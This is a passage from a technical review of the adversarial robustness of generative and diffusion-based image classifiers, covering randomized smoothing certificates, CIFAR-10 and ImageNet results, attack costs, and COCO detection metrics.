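The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so with σ = 0.5, R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The reason is easiest to see with two classes. Of the classifiers that give the correct class 90% of the votes, the easiest to attack has a flat boundary between the classes. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the correct side, the image must be 1.28 standard deviations from that boundary, which is a distance of 0.64 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. An attacker must move the image that far to tie the vote.

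Researchers can't compute pA exactly for a neural network, so they estimate a statistical lower bound on it from N noisy copies of the input. Chen allows a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong and sets pB to 1 − pA, which can make the radius smaller than a separate estimate of pB would. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates that don't rely on sampling, argues that even this error rate is too high for security-critical uses.

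The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is about 0.9993, so R can't exceed 3.2σ, or 0.80 at σ = 0.25. With 1,000 copies the maximum is 0.62. Certifying a larger radius requires more copies or more noise, and more noise makes the images harder to classify.

### A diffusion classifier for noisy images

Smoothing is useful only if the underlying classifier can recognise noisy images. Early methods trained networks on such images, but another approach is to remove the noise first. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) uses an existing diffusion model to clean each noisy copy in a single step, then classifies the result with an existing discriminative classifier. This resembles DiffPure, but the smoothing guarantee covers the whole system, so it holds even if an attacker can differentiate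 through the denoiser.

Chen instead adapted the diffusion classifier to work on noisy images directly. The original version starts from a clean image and adds noise at every level. If the input already contains noise of strength σ, only the levels above σ are available, so Chen derived an ELBO for the noisy image that uses only those levels.

An approximate version worked better than the exact one. It classifies each noisy copy as follows:

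1. Have the network estimate the clean image once, without a label.
2. Add further noise to the noisy copy to reach a higher noise level.
3. Have the network estimate the clean image again, this time under each candidate label.
4. Measure the squared distance between each of these estimates and the first one.
5. Repeat over many noise levels and choose the label with the smallest weighted total.

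Randomized smoothing then takes a vote over the labels of all the copies. Chen calls the underlying classifiers noised diffusion classifiers, and attributes the approximate version's advantage partly to an averaging effect that requires almost no extra computation.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. The clean accuracy in the table is for the noise setting used at radius 0.25.

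| Method | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images | 75.0% | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| Boosting, an ensemble trained for smoothing | 83.4% | 70.6% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 38.8% |
| DensePure, which denoises repeatedly and votes | 87.6% | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned classifier | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
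| Noised diffusion classifier, exact, 100 levels | 89.1% | 77.4% | 60.0% | 35.7% | 24.4% |
| Noised diffusion classifier, approximate, 100 levels | 89.5% | 80.7% | 68.8% | 50.8% | 35.2% |
| Noised diffusion classifier, approximate, 1,000 levels | 91.2% | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

The approximate classifier with 1,000 levels leads at the first three radii. At a radius of 1.0, where its clean accuracy falls to 77.3%, it is slightly behind Boosting. The approximate classifier needed no training data beyond CIFAR-10, whereas DensePure and the fine-tuned classifier of Carlini and colleagues benefited from pretraining on a larger set of images.

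Chen's comparison makes the lead over Carlini and colleagues look larger by giving their certified accuracy as 73.8% at radius 0.25 and 56.2% at 0.5, which puts the lead at 8.4 and 14.5 points. Their published results with fine-tuning are 79.3% and 65.5%, which reduces the lead to 2.9 and 5.2 points. Chen tested only 512 images, so the margin of error is about three points at 0.25 and four at 0.5, while Carlini and colleagues used the whole test set.

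On the other hand, Chen used 10,000 noisy copies per image, while the earlier methods used 100,000. This puts the noised classifier at a disadvantage, especially near the largest radius that each noise setting allows. Its lead at radii 0.5 and 0.75 is therefore probably real.

The usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, which is larger than every radius in the table. The certificates therefore don't show whether RDC's robust accuracy at that limit would fall under a stronger attack.

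They are more informative about the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Apart from a small chance of statistical error, no attack within that limit can reduce the smoothed classifier's accuracy on these images below 70.7%. The original diffusion classifier kept 76.95% accuracy under attack at the same limit, but it is a different classifier, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Chen expects the original to be the more robust of the two and recommends it for practical use, although its own certificate is much weaker.

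### ImageNet at 64 × 64

For ImageNet, Chen kept all 1,000 classes but shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels, citing a lack of 256 × 256 diffusion models that take a class label as input. A diffusion classifier needs such a model. Carlini and colleagues could work at higher resolution because their denoiser takes no label.

| Method | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images | 45.5% | 37.3% | 26.6% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
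| Network trained for consistent predictions under noise | 43.6% | 36.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% | 16.6% |
| Denoise, then classify | 41.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 21.7% |
| DensePure | 37.7% | 35.4% | 29.3% | 26.0% | 18.6% |
| Noised diffusion classifier | 54.4% | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

The test again used 512 images, with 1,000 noisy copies per image for the diffusion classifier and 10,000 for the others. For radii of 0.75 and 1.0, the diffusion classifier needed a higher noise level, at which its clean accuracy was only 43.5%. It still led by nearly nine percentage points at a radius of 0.25 and eleven at 1.0, much more than sampling error would explain.

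However, the baselines were weaker than the best available systems. No earlier paper had code for ImageNet at this size, so Chen retrained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, for the methods that train on noise. For the denoising methods, Chen shrank the images to 64 × 64, enlarged them to 256 × 256 and classified them with a small network trained without extra data. The comparison is fair in that every method gets the same image detail, but the denoising methods lose the advantage of being paired with a very accurate classifier.

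The radii are also small here. A change of 4/255 in every value of a 64 × 64 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, the same as a change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image.

### What a certificate costs

Certifying one image takes N · T′ · K network evaluations, where N is the number of noisy copies, T′ the number of noise levels and K the number of classes. For CIFAR-10 with 100 levels, that is 10,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁷. The text of the Chen paper gives 10⁸, which doesn't match its own formula. The figure for DensePure, 4 × 10⁸, also appears to be ten times too high, so the claim that DensePure needs four times as many evaluations probably still holds, but only in comparison with the 100-level version. The 1,000-level version, which gave the best results, needs two and a half times as many evaluations as DensePure.

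Denoising and classifying each copy once takes much less compute. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processed 825 images a second on a data-centre GPU, so 100,000 noisy copies take about two minutes.

For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, 1,000 copies and 100 noise levels, the formula gives 10⁸ evaluations per image. Chen estimates that these would take about 3 million seconds, or 35 days, on one consumer GPU. The program therefore first compares all the classes at a few noise levels, discards those with errors well above the lowest, and spends the remaining computation on the rest. This cuts the time to about 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours, per image. At that rate, certifying 512 images would take one GPU more than a year and a half.

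Using the same noisy copies for every class, as multi-head diffusion does, also reduces computation. With this change, eight noise levels were enough to preserve clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even so, Chen acknowledges that the classifiers are too slow for most real uses and that their benefits are mainly theoretical.

### Does the generative model earn the certificate?

The guarantee comes from averaging over noise. The formula for R depends only on σ and the vote shares, not on how the classifier reaches its decisions, so the same guarantee would hold for a classifier that has no generative model of images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses this property to treat the certificate as a function of the class probability alone.

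The classifier contributes by recognising noisy images, which ordinary training doesn't prepare it to do. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for several forms of smoothing with and without training on noise. With uniform noise, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 was 69.8% with such training and 10.2%, about the same as random guessing, without it. (The ℓ1 radius limits the sum of the changes to all values.)

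Diffusion training is a good way to learn to remove noise. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only at noise level σ = 0.5 and another across the full range of levels used in diffusion training. On images with noise at σ = 0.5, a standard classifier was 60.1% accurate after denoising with the first and 72.3% accurate with the second. They used only one denoising step because repeated random steps often added convincing details that weren't in the original image.

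There is less evidence that the diffusion model should also choose the label. In one experiment, Chen denoised each noisy copy with a diffusion model and passed the result to the original diffusion classifier. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 68.8% at radius 0.25, 53.1% at 0.5 and 41.2% at 0.75. Chen's replication of the method of Carlini and colleagues, with a convolutional classifier, reached 76.6%, 59.8% and 41.0%. After denoising, the discriminative network was therefore more accurate than the generative one at the two smaller radii and about equal at the largest. The noised classifier beats both, so its advantage seems to come from how it compares labels on the noisy image, rather than from Bayes' rule alone.

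The choice of weights also complicates the theoretical explanation. When Chen used the weights that make the score a true lower bound on the likelihood, the original diffusion classifier classified only 44.53% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.92% when he used the weights from the model's training. The derived weights emphasise low noise levels, where the label makes little difference to the prediction. Similarly, Fetaya and colleagues found that the label accounts for very little of an image's likelihood. The accurate classifier is still generative in that it compares how well the labels explain the image, but its scores are no longer the likelihood bounds needed to apply Bayes' rule.

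On ImageNet, the denoise-then-classify approach has produced much higher certified accuracy. Carlini and colleagues combined a 256 × 256 diffusion model with BEiT, a large transformer that has 88.6% clean accuracy on its own. They certified 71.1% of 1,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 38.3% for Chen's classifier. This isn't a fair comparison of the two decision methods, because BEiT had more pretraining and higher resolution. Noise of a given strength also does more damage to a 64 × 64 image, because fewer pixels show each object. Still, the best ImageNet certificates have not depended on a generative classifier.

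Later work has mostly built on the same approach. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that diffusion models misestimate the noise in an image, leaving errors that mislead the classifier applied after denoising. The paper reports that training this classifier to tolerate the errors gave state-of-the-art ℓ2 certificates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a classifier, but chooses the noise level separately for each image, so an image with a small margin can receive less noise than one with a large margin.

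Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that certification requires. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains a network to connect noisy images with clean ones directly, and reports better results than classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation of diffusion-based methods. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation and reports certification almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing. *LipNeXt* avoids sampling by limiting how fast an ordinary classifier's outputs can change as its input changes, and scales to models with billions of parameters.

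## Generative classifiers on full ImageNet

Chen's ImageNet certificates apply to images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Most ImageNet classifiers work at 224 × 224 or more and choose among 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. Generative classifiers have difficulty at this scale because the label accounts for a tiny share of an image's likelihood, as the bit count showed, and because they normally have to compute a separate likelihood for every class.

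Researchers have tried an invertible network, diffusion models and an autoregressive model. Each can classify clean images fairly well, but there are results under deliberate attack only for the invertible network, and they are not encouraging.

### An invertible network with an adjustable loss

Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, built a normalizing flow for 224 × 224 images. As in the flows of Fetaya and colleagues, the network turns an image x into a list z of the same length, here 150,528 numbers, and each class has its own normal distribution over z. These distributions all have the same width and differ only in their centres μ_y:

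log p(x|y) = −½ ‖z − μ_y‖² + log |det J| + constant

The determinant term again cancels between classes, so with equal priors the classifier picks the class whose centre is closest to z. The network computes z in one pass, and comparing z with 1,000 centres adds little computation, so this design avoids most of the work of scoring each class separately.

The network follows the layout of ResNet-50 as closely as an invertible network can. Each block splits its input in half and uses one half to compute a scale and a shift for the other. The half used for this computation passes through unchanged, so one can recompute the scale and shift and undo the step exactly. The network has 77.5 million parameters, three times as many as ResNet-50, and one pass takes about twice as much computation.

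The training objective comes from information theory. It is called the information bottleneck, and in its general form the aim is to minimise

I(X, Z) − β I(Y, Z)

where X is the image, Y the label and Z the network's features. I stands for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. For a photograph of a terrier on a lawn, the ideal features would identify the terrier and contain nothing about the lawn. The weight β sets how much the information about the label is worth compared with the information about the image.

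An invertible network can't discard the lawn, because z is enough to recover the whole image. Without some change to the set-up, I(X, Z) isn't even well defined. Adding very slight noise to the images solves this problem, and the objective then reduces to a loss with two terms, apart from constants:

loss = −log p(x) / D − β log p(y|x)

D is the number of values in the image. It doesn't appear in the paper's formula, but the reported losses match the reported bits per value only if the first term is an average over values. So even at β = 1, the label has about 150,000 times as much weight relative to the image as in a plain likelihood. This objective is close to the reweighted training of Fetaya and colleagues, but with an adjustable weight. Setting β to 0 gives an ordinary flow that ignores the labels, and an infinite β trains the network only to classify.

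The last column of the table shows how much an attack had to change an image to fool each network. It gives the average distance per pixel between the original and the altered image, with colour values running from 0 to 1.

| β | Clean accuracy | Bits per value | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 8.72 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 0.009 |
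| 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 0.008 |
| Infinite | 76.3% | 47.01 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | none | 0.008 |

At high β, the flow comes within about one point of ResNet-50's accuracy, a large improvement on the autoencoders that misclassified half of CIFAR-10. But from β = 4 upwards, it needs more than the 8 bits per value that an uncompressed image takes, so it is hard to argue that these versions have learned what images look like. At β = 1 and 2, the flow does model images to some extent, but it is about ten and six points less accurate than ResNet-50, respectively.

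### How the attacks went

Mackowiak and colleagues attacked each network with the Carlini–Wagner method on the same 200 test images. They paired each image with a random wrong class and searched for the smallest change that would make the network predict that class. This is harder than causing just any error, but the attack succeeded on every image, for ResNet-50 and for the flow at every β in the table.

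The comparison therefore depends on how much an image must change to fool each classifier. Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that fooling the generative classifier takes changes roughly twice as large as fooling ResNet-50. This is true at β = 1, but the advantage shrinks as β rises and is gone by β = 32. Even at β = 1, the average pixel changed by only about 4 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 2 for ResNet-50.

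The true distances may be smaller, because the attack was not tuned separately for each image. It balances the size of the change against the need to reach the target class, and the researchers used one fixed balance for all images and models. They chose the lowest setting that gave 100% success everywhere, which was probably higher than necessary for many images.

The flow was also more confident in its mistakes than ResNet-50. At β = 1 and 2, it gave the wrong class a probability of almost 100%, although the attack required only a narrow lead. ResNet-50's average confidence under the same attack was 67%. The flow's confidence rose while the attack was still shrinking the change to the image, so some of the smallest successful changes also produced the highest confidence. Mackowiak and colleagues acknowledge that generative classifiers seem more vulnerable than ResNet-50 in this respect.

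A generative classifier can also reject images with an unusual likelihood. The paper's detector flags likelihoods that are too low or too high compared with those of the training images. Its score is the chance that it rates a random attacked image as more unusual than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. At β = 1, the score was 92% against the ordinary attack. An attack that also pushed the image towards a typical likelihood lowered the score to 75%, but it needed an average change of 0.031 instead of 0.016. At β = 2, this second attack lowered the score from 77% to 37%, so the detector usually rated attacked images as less unusual than clean ones.

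The altered images show that the attack did this by adding noise and slightly reducing the contrast to compensate. Noise-like changes lower an image's likelihood, while reducing its contrast raises it, because the flow gives flat, low-contrast images unnaturally high likelihoods. A larger weight on evading the detector might have lowered the score at β = 1 further, since the score was still falling at the largest weight tested.

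The flow did worse than ResNet-50 at every β on images with accidental damage such as noise, blur and snow. The detector at β = 2 recognised some of these corruptions, scoring about 95% for random noise and 97% for fog. But it scored only 31% for snow and 44% for changes in brightness, so users couldn't rely on it to warn them of a damaged picture.

### Diffusion classifiers at ordinary resolution

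Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, classified images by the same rule as the CIFAR-10 diffusion classifier. For ImageNet, they used an existing model, the Diffusion Transformer (DiT), trained only on ImageNet, at resolutions of 256 × 256 and 512 × 512, without training a classifier. They tested 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images to save computation, and report that the accuracy approaches that of the best discriminative classifiers.

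A later comparison on a smaller task gives a sense of the remaining gap. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, tested several classifiers on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each. The DiT classifier reached 90.3%, compared with 91.9% for ResNet-50 and 94.2% for the best transformer. All the models had learned only from ImageNet, so differences in training data don't explain the result. (The flow of Mackowiak and colleagues got only 51.1% in this test. It had managed 67.3% on the much harder task with 1,000 classes, so the new figure probably reflects some difference in set-up.)

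Unlike the CIFAR-10 models, DiT is a latent diffusion model, in which an autoencoder first compresses the image and the diffusion model adds and removes noise only in the compressed version. On CIFAR-10, noise added directly to the pixels could partly mask an attacker's changes, but in DiT those changes pass through the encoder before any noise is added. The encoder is an ordinary neural network, and an attacker may be able to find a small pixel change that it turns into a large change in the compressed image. Schott and colleagues removed the encoder from ABS at test time because of this risk. Robustness measured on CIFAR-10 therefore might not carry over to DiT, even if both classifiers follow the same rule.

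### Unusual photographs and misleading backgrounds

Most robustness claims for ImageNet diffusion classifiers are about natural shifts, which are differences between training and test images that nobody designed to fool the classifier. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found effective robustness, meaning that the classifier did better on shifted images than its accuracy on ordinary ones would predict. High accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for effective robustness.

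Chen, Inouye and Gao tested five kinds of shift. The table includes three: drawings instead of photographs (ImageNet-Sketch), everyday objects in unusual positions and settings (ObjectNet), and difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A).

| Classifier | ImageNet-100 | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 45.5% | 34.7% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 92.1% | 50.3% | 37.0% | 6.8% |
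| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 94.2% | 52.0% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| DiT diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 53.7% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Autoregressive classifier | 89.3% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 10.0% |

The diffusion classifier does well on drawings, but on ObjectNet it does worse than every discriminative network in the table. Each shifted test used about 1,000 images, so the margin of error is around three points. The classifier's lead over ResNet-50 on drawings is clearly larger than that margin, but its 1.7-point lead over ViT-B/16 is within it.

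The A in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", but its "natural adversarial examples" are unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. ResNet-50 therefore gets a very low score almost by construction, and the selection probably lowers the scores of related networks too. Beating a ResNet on these photographs is weak evidence that the diffusion classifier would resist an attack aimed at it.

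*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) studied a more specific problem, misleading correlations. In the CelebA dataset, the task is to decide whether a person's hair is blond, and very few of the blond people in the training images are men. A classifier that treats "man" as evidence against blond hair can do well on average but fail on blond men. The paper therefore measured accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, as well as average accuracy.

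They tested their generative classifiers on five datasets, none of them ImageNet. On four of them (three of images and one of text), the classifiers had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinarily trained networks. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the kind of bird, the diffusion classifier reached 79.4% and an ordinary network 32.2%. On CelebA the figures were 69.4% and 50.5%, although a simple method that balances the classes in training reached 68.9%. The fifth dataset consists of microscope images, and its test images came from a hospital that was absent from the training data. Accuracy on that hospital's images was 90.8% for the diffusion classifier and 78.3% for an ordinary network.

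The proposed explanation is that once a discriminative network can label most images correctly from the background, its loss is close to zero, so further training does little to make it learn about the bird. A generative model has to account for the whole image, so it must learn about the bird as well. In text experiments, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that a discriminative model's gradients soon vanished on examples where the shortcut worked, while a generative model's did not. Adding a general model of the input, p(x), to discriminative training didn't help, so the gain seems to depend on modelling p(x|y) and using it to classify.

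Generative classifiers don't always do better than discriminative ones. In an artificial problem with one reliable feature, one misleading feature and many noisy ones, the generative method made almost no use of the misleading feature as long as the reliable one varied little within each class. When the reliable feature was four times as variable, the discriminative method did better on both ordinary and shifted data.

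Adversarial attacks pose a different problem from natural shifts. A photo of a blond man is still a natural image, and a classifier labels it correctly if it relies on hair rather than gender. An adversarial change can alter the evidence from hair, face and background at once, and it can push the image into regions where the model's likelihoods are wrong. Li, Kumar and Pathak distinguish attacks from natural shifts, and cite earlier findings that robustness to attacks doesn't carry over to natural shifts. There is no reason to expect robustness to natural shifts to carry over to attacks either. The flow and the score-based model also estimate p(x|y), yet attacks defeated both.

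### What it costs to classify and to attack

A diffusion classifier needs many noise samples for every class. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues describe 250 evaluations per class on ImageNet, which would be 250,000 per image if they applied this to all 1,000 classes. Chen, Inouye and Gao describe a cheaper two-stage procedure from the same work. The classifier scores every class with 25 noise samples, keeps the best five, and scores those with 250 samples each:

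25 × 1,000 + 250 × 5 = 26,250 network evaluations per image

The second stage matters for accuracy. On ImageNet-100, the classifier reached 86.3% with the first stage alone and 90.3% with both.

One can estimate the diffusion classifier's running time on full ImageNet from the 100-class task, where its two stages need 3,750 evaluations per image. Chen, Inouye and Gao report a time of 83 hours and 40 minutes for all 5,000 images on one workstation GPU, which is about 60 seconds per image, or 62 evaluations per second. ResNet-50 classified the same images in 7 seconds. At 62 evaluations per second, the diffusion classifier would need seven minutes per image for the full 1,000-class task, and about eight months for the 50,000 validation images.

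An attack takes even longer, because every step needs a gradient. Computing the gradient usually takes about twice as long as the evaluation, so one step of PGD through the whole procedure would take roughly 21 minutes. A 100-step attack would take 35 hours per image, and a test on 512 images, the number used for RDC on CIFAR-10, would take about two years on one GPU. The classifier's noise is also random, and if the attacker averaged each gradient over ten separate draws to reduce the randomness, the test would take about twenty years.

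This is the main reason full-ImageNet robust accuracy is so rarely measured for diffusion classifiers. Huang and colleagues likewise say that the computation grows with the number of classes and limits full evaluation on ImageNet. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, think diffusion classifiers need too much computation to be very practical and are more useful for studying what the models have learned. Testing RDC on nine broad ImageNet classes avoided most of this computation.

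However, an attacker doesn't have to compute gradients for every class. The classifier makes a mistake as soon as one wrong class scores better than the right one, so the attack can use only the right class and a few likely wrong ones. With six classes and 25 noise samples each, a step needs 150 evaluations instead of 26,250. A 100-step attack would then take about 12 minutes per image at the speed above, and 512 images would take four or five days.

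This lower-compute attack would show that the classifier is vulnerable if it worked, but a failed attack would be much weaker evidence of robustness, because the gradients would be noisy and the attacker might have picked the wrong rival classes. The compute needed for a full attack is therefore mostly an obstacle to claims of robustness. A group with a few GPUs could still look for an easy way to fool the classifier.

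Running a standard attack unchanged wouldn't solve the problem. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a purification method, cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences because of gradient masking, and notes that PGD with averaged gradients is more effective. Its own comparison still uses AutoAttack, with exact gradients through the whole defence, to make the results comparable with adversarial training. Purification is easier to test on ImageNet because the diffusion model cleans each image once, regardless of the number of classes, and an ordinary network such as ResNet-101 then classifies it.

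### A faster classifier that predicts image tokens

Chen, Inouye and Gao reduced the computation by replacing the diffusion model with a visual autoregressive (VAR) model. Autoregressive models predict a sequence one part at a time, as a language model predicts text. To turn a picture into a sequence, an encoder first computes a grid of feature vectors. The program then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, and the number of that entry is called a token.

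VAR arranges the tokens in grids of increasing resolution, from a single token for the whole image to a fine grid. The model predicts each grid r_k from the coarser ones and the class label:

p(x|y) = p(r₁|y) · p(r₂|r₁, y) · … · p(r_K|r₁, …, r_{K−1}, y)

All the tokens of an existing image are known, so one pass through the network gives every factor in this product. The classifier needs one pass per class, whereas the diffusion classifier needs dozens or hundreds. The result is also an exact likelihood for the tokens rather than a lower bound.

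The simple version was 83.3% accurate on ImageNet-100, seven points below the diffusion classifier. Two additions closed most of the gap. The first fine-tunes the model to raise an image's likelihood under its correct label and lower it under a wrong one, which alone increased accuracy to 88.7%. The second adds slight random noise to the feature vectors several times and sums the resulting likelihoods, which alone increased accuracy to 88.3%.

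To save time, the final classifier works in stages:

1. Score every class using only the six coarsest grids, and keep the best ten.
2. Score those ten using all the grids, and keep the best three.
3. Score the last three with the smoothed likelihood, using three noisy copies.

The early stage takes little compute because coarse grids contain few tokens. The first five grids hold only 55 of the 680 tokens, but these are often enough to tell a fish from a hen. The later stages can then distinguish between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog.

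The classifier reached 89.3% in 31 minutes, less than one percentage point below the two-stage diffusion classifier and about 160 times as fast. Its running time still grows with the number of classes, but only the first stage would have to handle all 1,000. Even if the total time grew tenfold, an image would take less than four seconds.

Chen, Inouye and Gao tested this classifier only on natural shifts, not on attacks. It did better than the ResNets on ImageNet-A but showed no clear advantage elsewhere. On drawings it scored 34.0%, almost 20 points below the diffusion classifier and well below every ResNet and transformer tested. They conclude that the robustness reported for diffusion models doesn't extend to VAR, and suggest that diffusion models get it from learning to remove noise rather than from the generative objective. That explanation agrees with the CIFAR-10 evidence, although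 VAR also differs from DiT in its architecture and image representation.

### Why the unstable tokens matter

Before adding the smoothing, Chen, Inouye and Gao noticed that the likelihoods were unstable. They added slight random noise to an image's feature vectors and turned the result back into a picture. The two pictures looked almost identical, but 69% of the tokens had changed and the likelihood was noticeably different.

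The matching step causes this. When a feature vector lies almost halfway between two entries in the list, a tiny change can switch its match from one to the other. The replacement may look nearly the same, but the model receives a different token number. A changed token also alters the context for all the finer grids, so its effect on the likelihood can spread.

This experiment added random noise to the features rather than attacking the pixels. But if random noise can change most of the tokens, an attacker who chose the change deliberately could probably do more. The attacker would only need to find a combination of tokens that is more likely under the wrong label, even if the picture didn't look like another class. This weakens the usual argument for generative classifiers, which is that a small change to the image should only slightly change how well it fits each class.

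The matching step would also complicate a robustness test. Most tiny pixel changes leave a given token unchanged, and the few that cross a boundary change it abruptly. The exact gradient through this step is therefore zero almost everywhere, which is a well-known form of gradient masking. Ordinary PGD might fail even if adversarial examples were abundant. A fair test would need a substitute gradient, such as one that ignores the matching step, or an attack that doesn't use gradients.

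The smoothing helps with clean accuracy, but the final classifier averages over only three noisy copies, compared with at least 1,000 in the randomized smoothing that Chen used for certificates. It also adds the noise after the encoder, so the smoothing provides no guarantee for changes to the pixels.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet in 2026

For comparison, ordinary networks with adversarial training still classify more than half of ImageNet correctly under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues trained two networks of moderate size, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the transformer ViT-B/16, both pretrained without labels on a large image collection. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

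| Training | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 71.9% / 49.4% | 73.8% / 51.6% |
| With diffusion features as a guide | 74.5% / 51.8% | 76.2% / 53.0% |
| With 4 million generated images | 74.4% / 54.3% | 74.7% / 54.9% |
| With both | 76.3% / 56.4% | 76.9% / 55.5% |

The best of these networks have about the same clean accuracy as the flow of Mackowiak and colleagues at its most accurate setting, where that flow had no advantage over an undefended ResNet-50. Larger networks may do better. Attacks still make the networks misclassify about a quarter of the images they otherwise classify correctly. Robustness against other kinds of change also varies. ConvNeXt-B was slightly ahead of the transformer with both additions under the ℓ∞ limit used in training, but with an ℓ2 limit of 2.0 it kept only 47.6%, while the transformer kept 55.8%.

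As on CIFAR-10, diffusion models contribute to these results by generating extra training images and guiding the classifier's features. For the guidance, Huang and colleagues add a loss term that encourages the classifier's features for an adversarial image to resemble the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original. This makes ImageNet training about 13% slower but adds no computation when classifying an image.

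The researchers also tried to guide the classifier with features from three other models, DINOv3, MAE and CLIP. In every case, training collapsed within a few epochs, even when they gave the guiding term much less weight. The researchers suggest that these features aren't stable enough when the input changes, because the models never learned to remove noise. However, DINOv3 did work as a starting point for robust training.

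### Frozen diffusion features

*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* also covers ImageNet, using small classifiers on frozen diffusion features without adversarial training. The method adds a fixed amount of noise to the image, passes it through the diffusion network once and reads features from a middle layer. A linear classifier on these features had 61.9% clean accuracy and 46.3% under a 10-step PGD attack. A classifier with an attention layer, at a higher noise level, had 74.3% clean accuracy and 39.0% under attack.

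The 46.3% isn't comparable to the results of adversarial training, although the figures look close. The paper doesn't state the size limit for the ImageNet attack, and its CIFAR-10 results cast doubt on the attack. One CIFAR-10 classifier had 82% clean accuracy, 81.6% under the 10-step attack and 5.6% under a 20-step version. Ten more steps shouldn't make that much difference if the shorter attack is working properly. Another classifier scored 56% under AutoAttack but 44.4% under one of AutoAttack's own components, which shouldn't happen if both tests use the same settings and images.

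When Huang and colleagues averaged gradients over the random noise, the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 classifier fell from the reported 46.0% to 17.3%. Nobody seems to have repeated this check on ImageNet, but the ImageNet classifiers use the same noise at test time, so a similar drop is likely.

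## COCO and images with many objects

Every ImageNet photograph has a single correct label, even if it shows several things. The COCO task is to identify and locate every object from 80 categories. Nobody appears to have published an attack on a generative or Bayesian classifier or detector on COCO, so their robustness there is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from easier tasks and from adversarially trained detectors.

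### How COCO scores a detector

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. The scoring program compares each box with the one a person drew, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.67.

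For each category, the program then ranks all the boxes by confidence and works down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose the test images contain four dogs, and the detector returns four "dog" boxes, of which only the third-ranked is wrong. The first two boxes find half the dogs at a precision of 1, and the fourth finds another quarter at a precision of 0.75. The detector misses the last dog, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69.

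The main COCO metric averages AP over the 80 categories and over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The shifted box above would count as correct at four of these thresholds. AP50, a more lenient measure, uses only the 0.50 threshold. Neither metric is a share of images, so COCO results can't be compared directly with robust accuracy on ImageNet.

An attacker also has more ways to succeed against an object detector than against a classifier. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that make real objects vanish, create false ones or change the labels.

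### Bayes' rule with 2⁸⁰ possible answers

The generative classifiers tested on the other datasets treat classes as mutually exclusive. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, for example, assumes that each image belongs to exactly one of K classes. If a photograph shows a person, a dog and a bicycle, the three correct labels have to share a total probability of 1.

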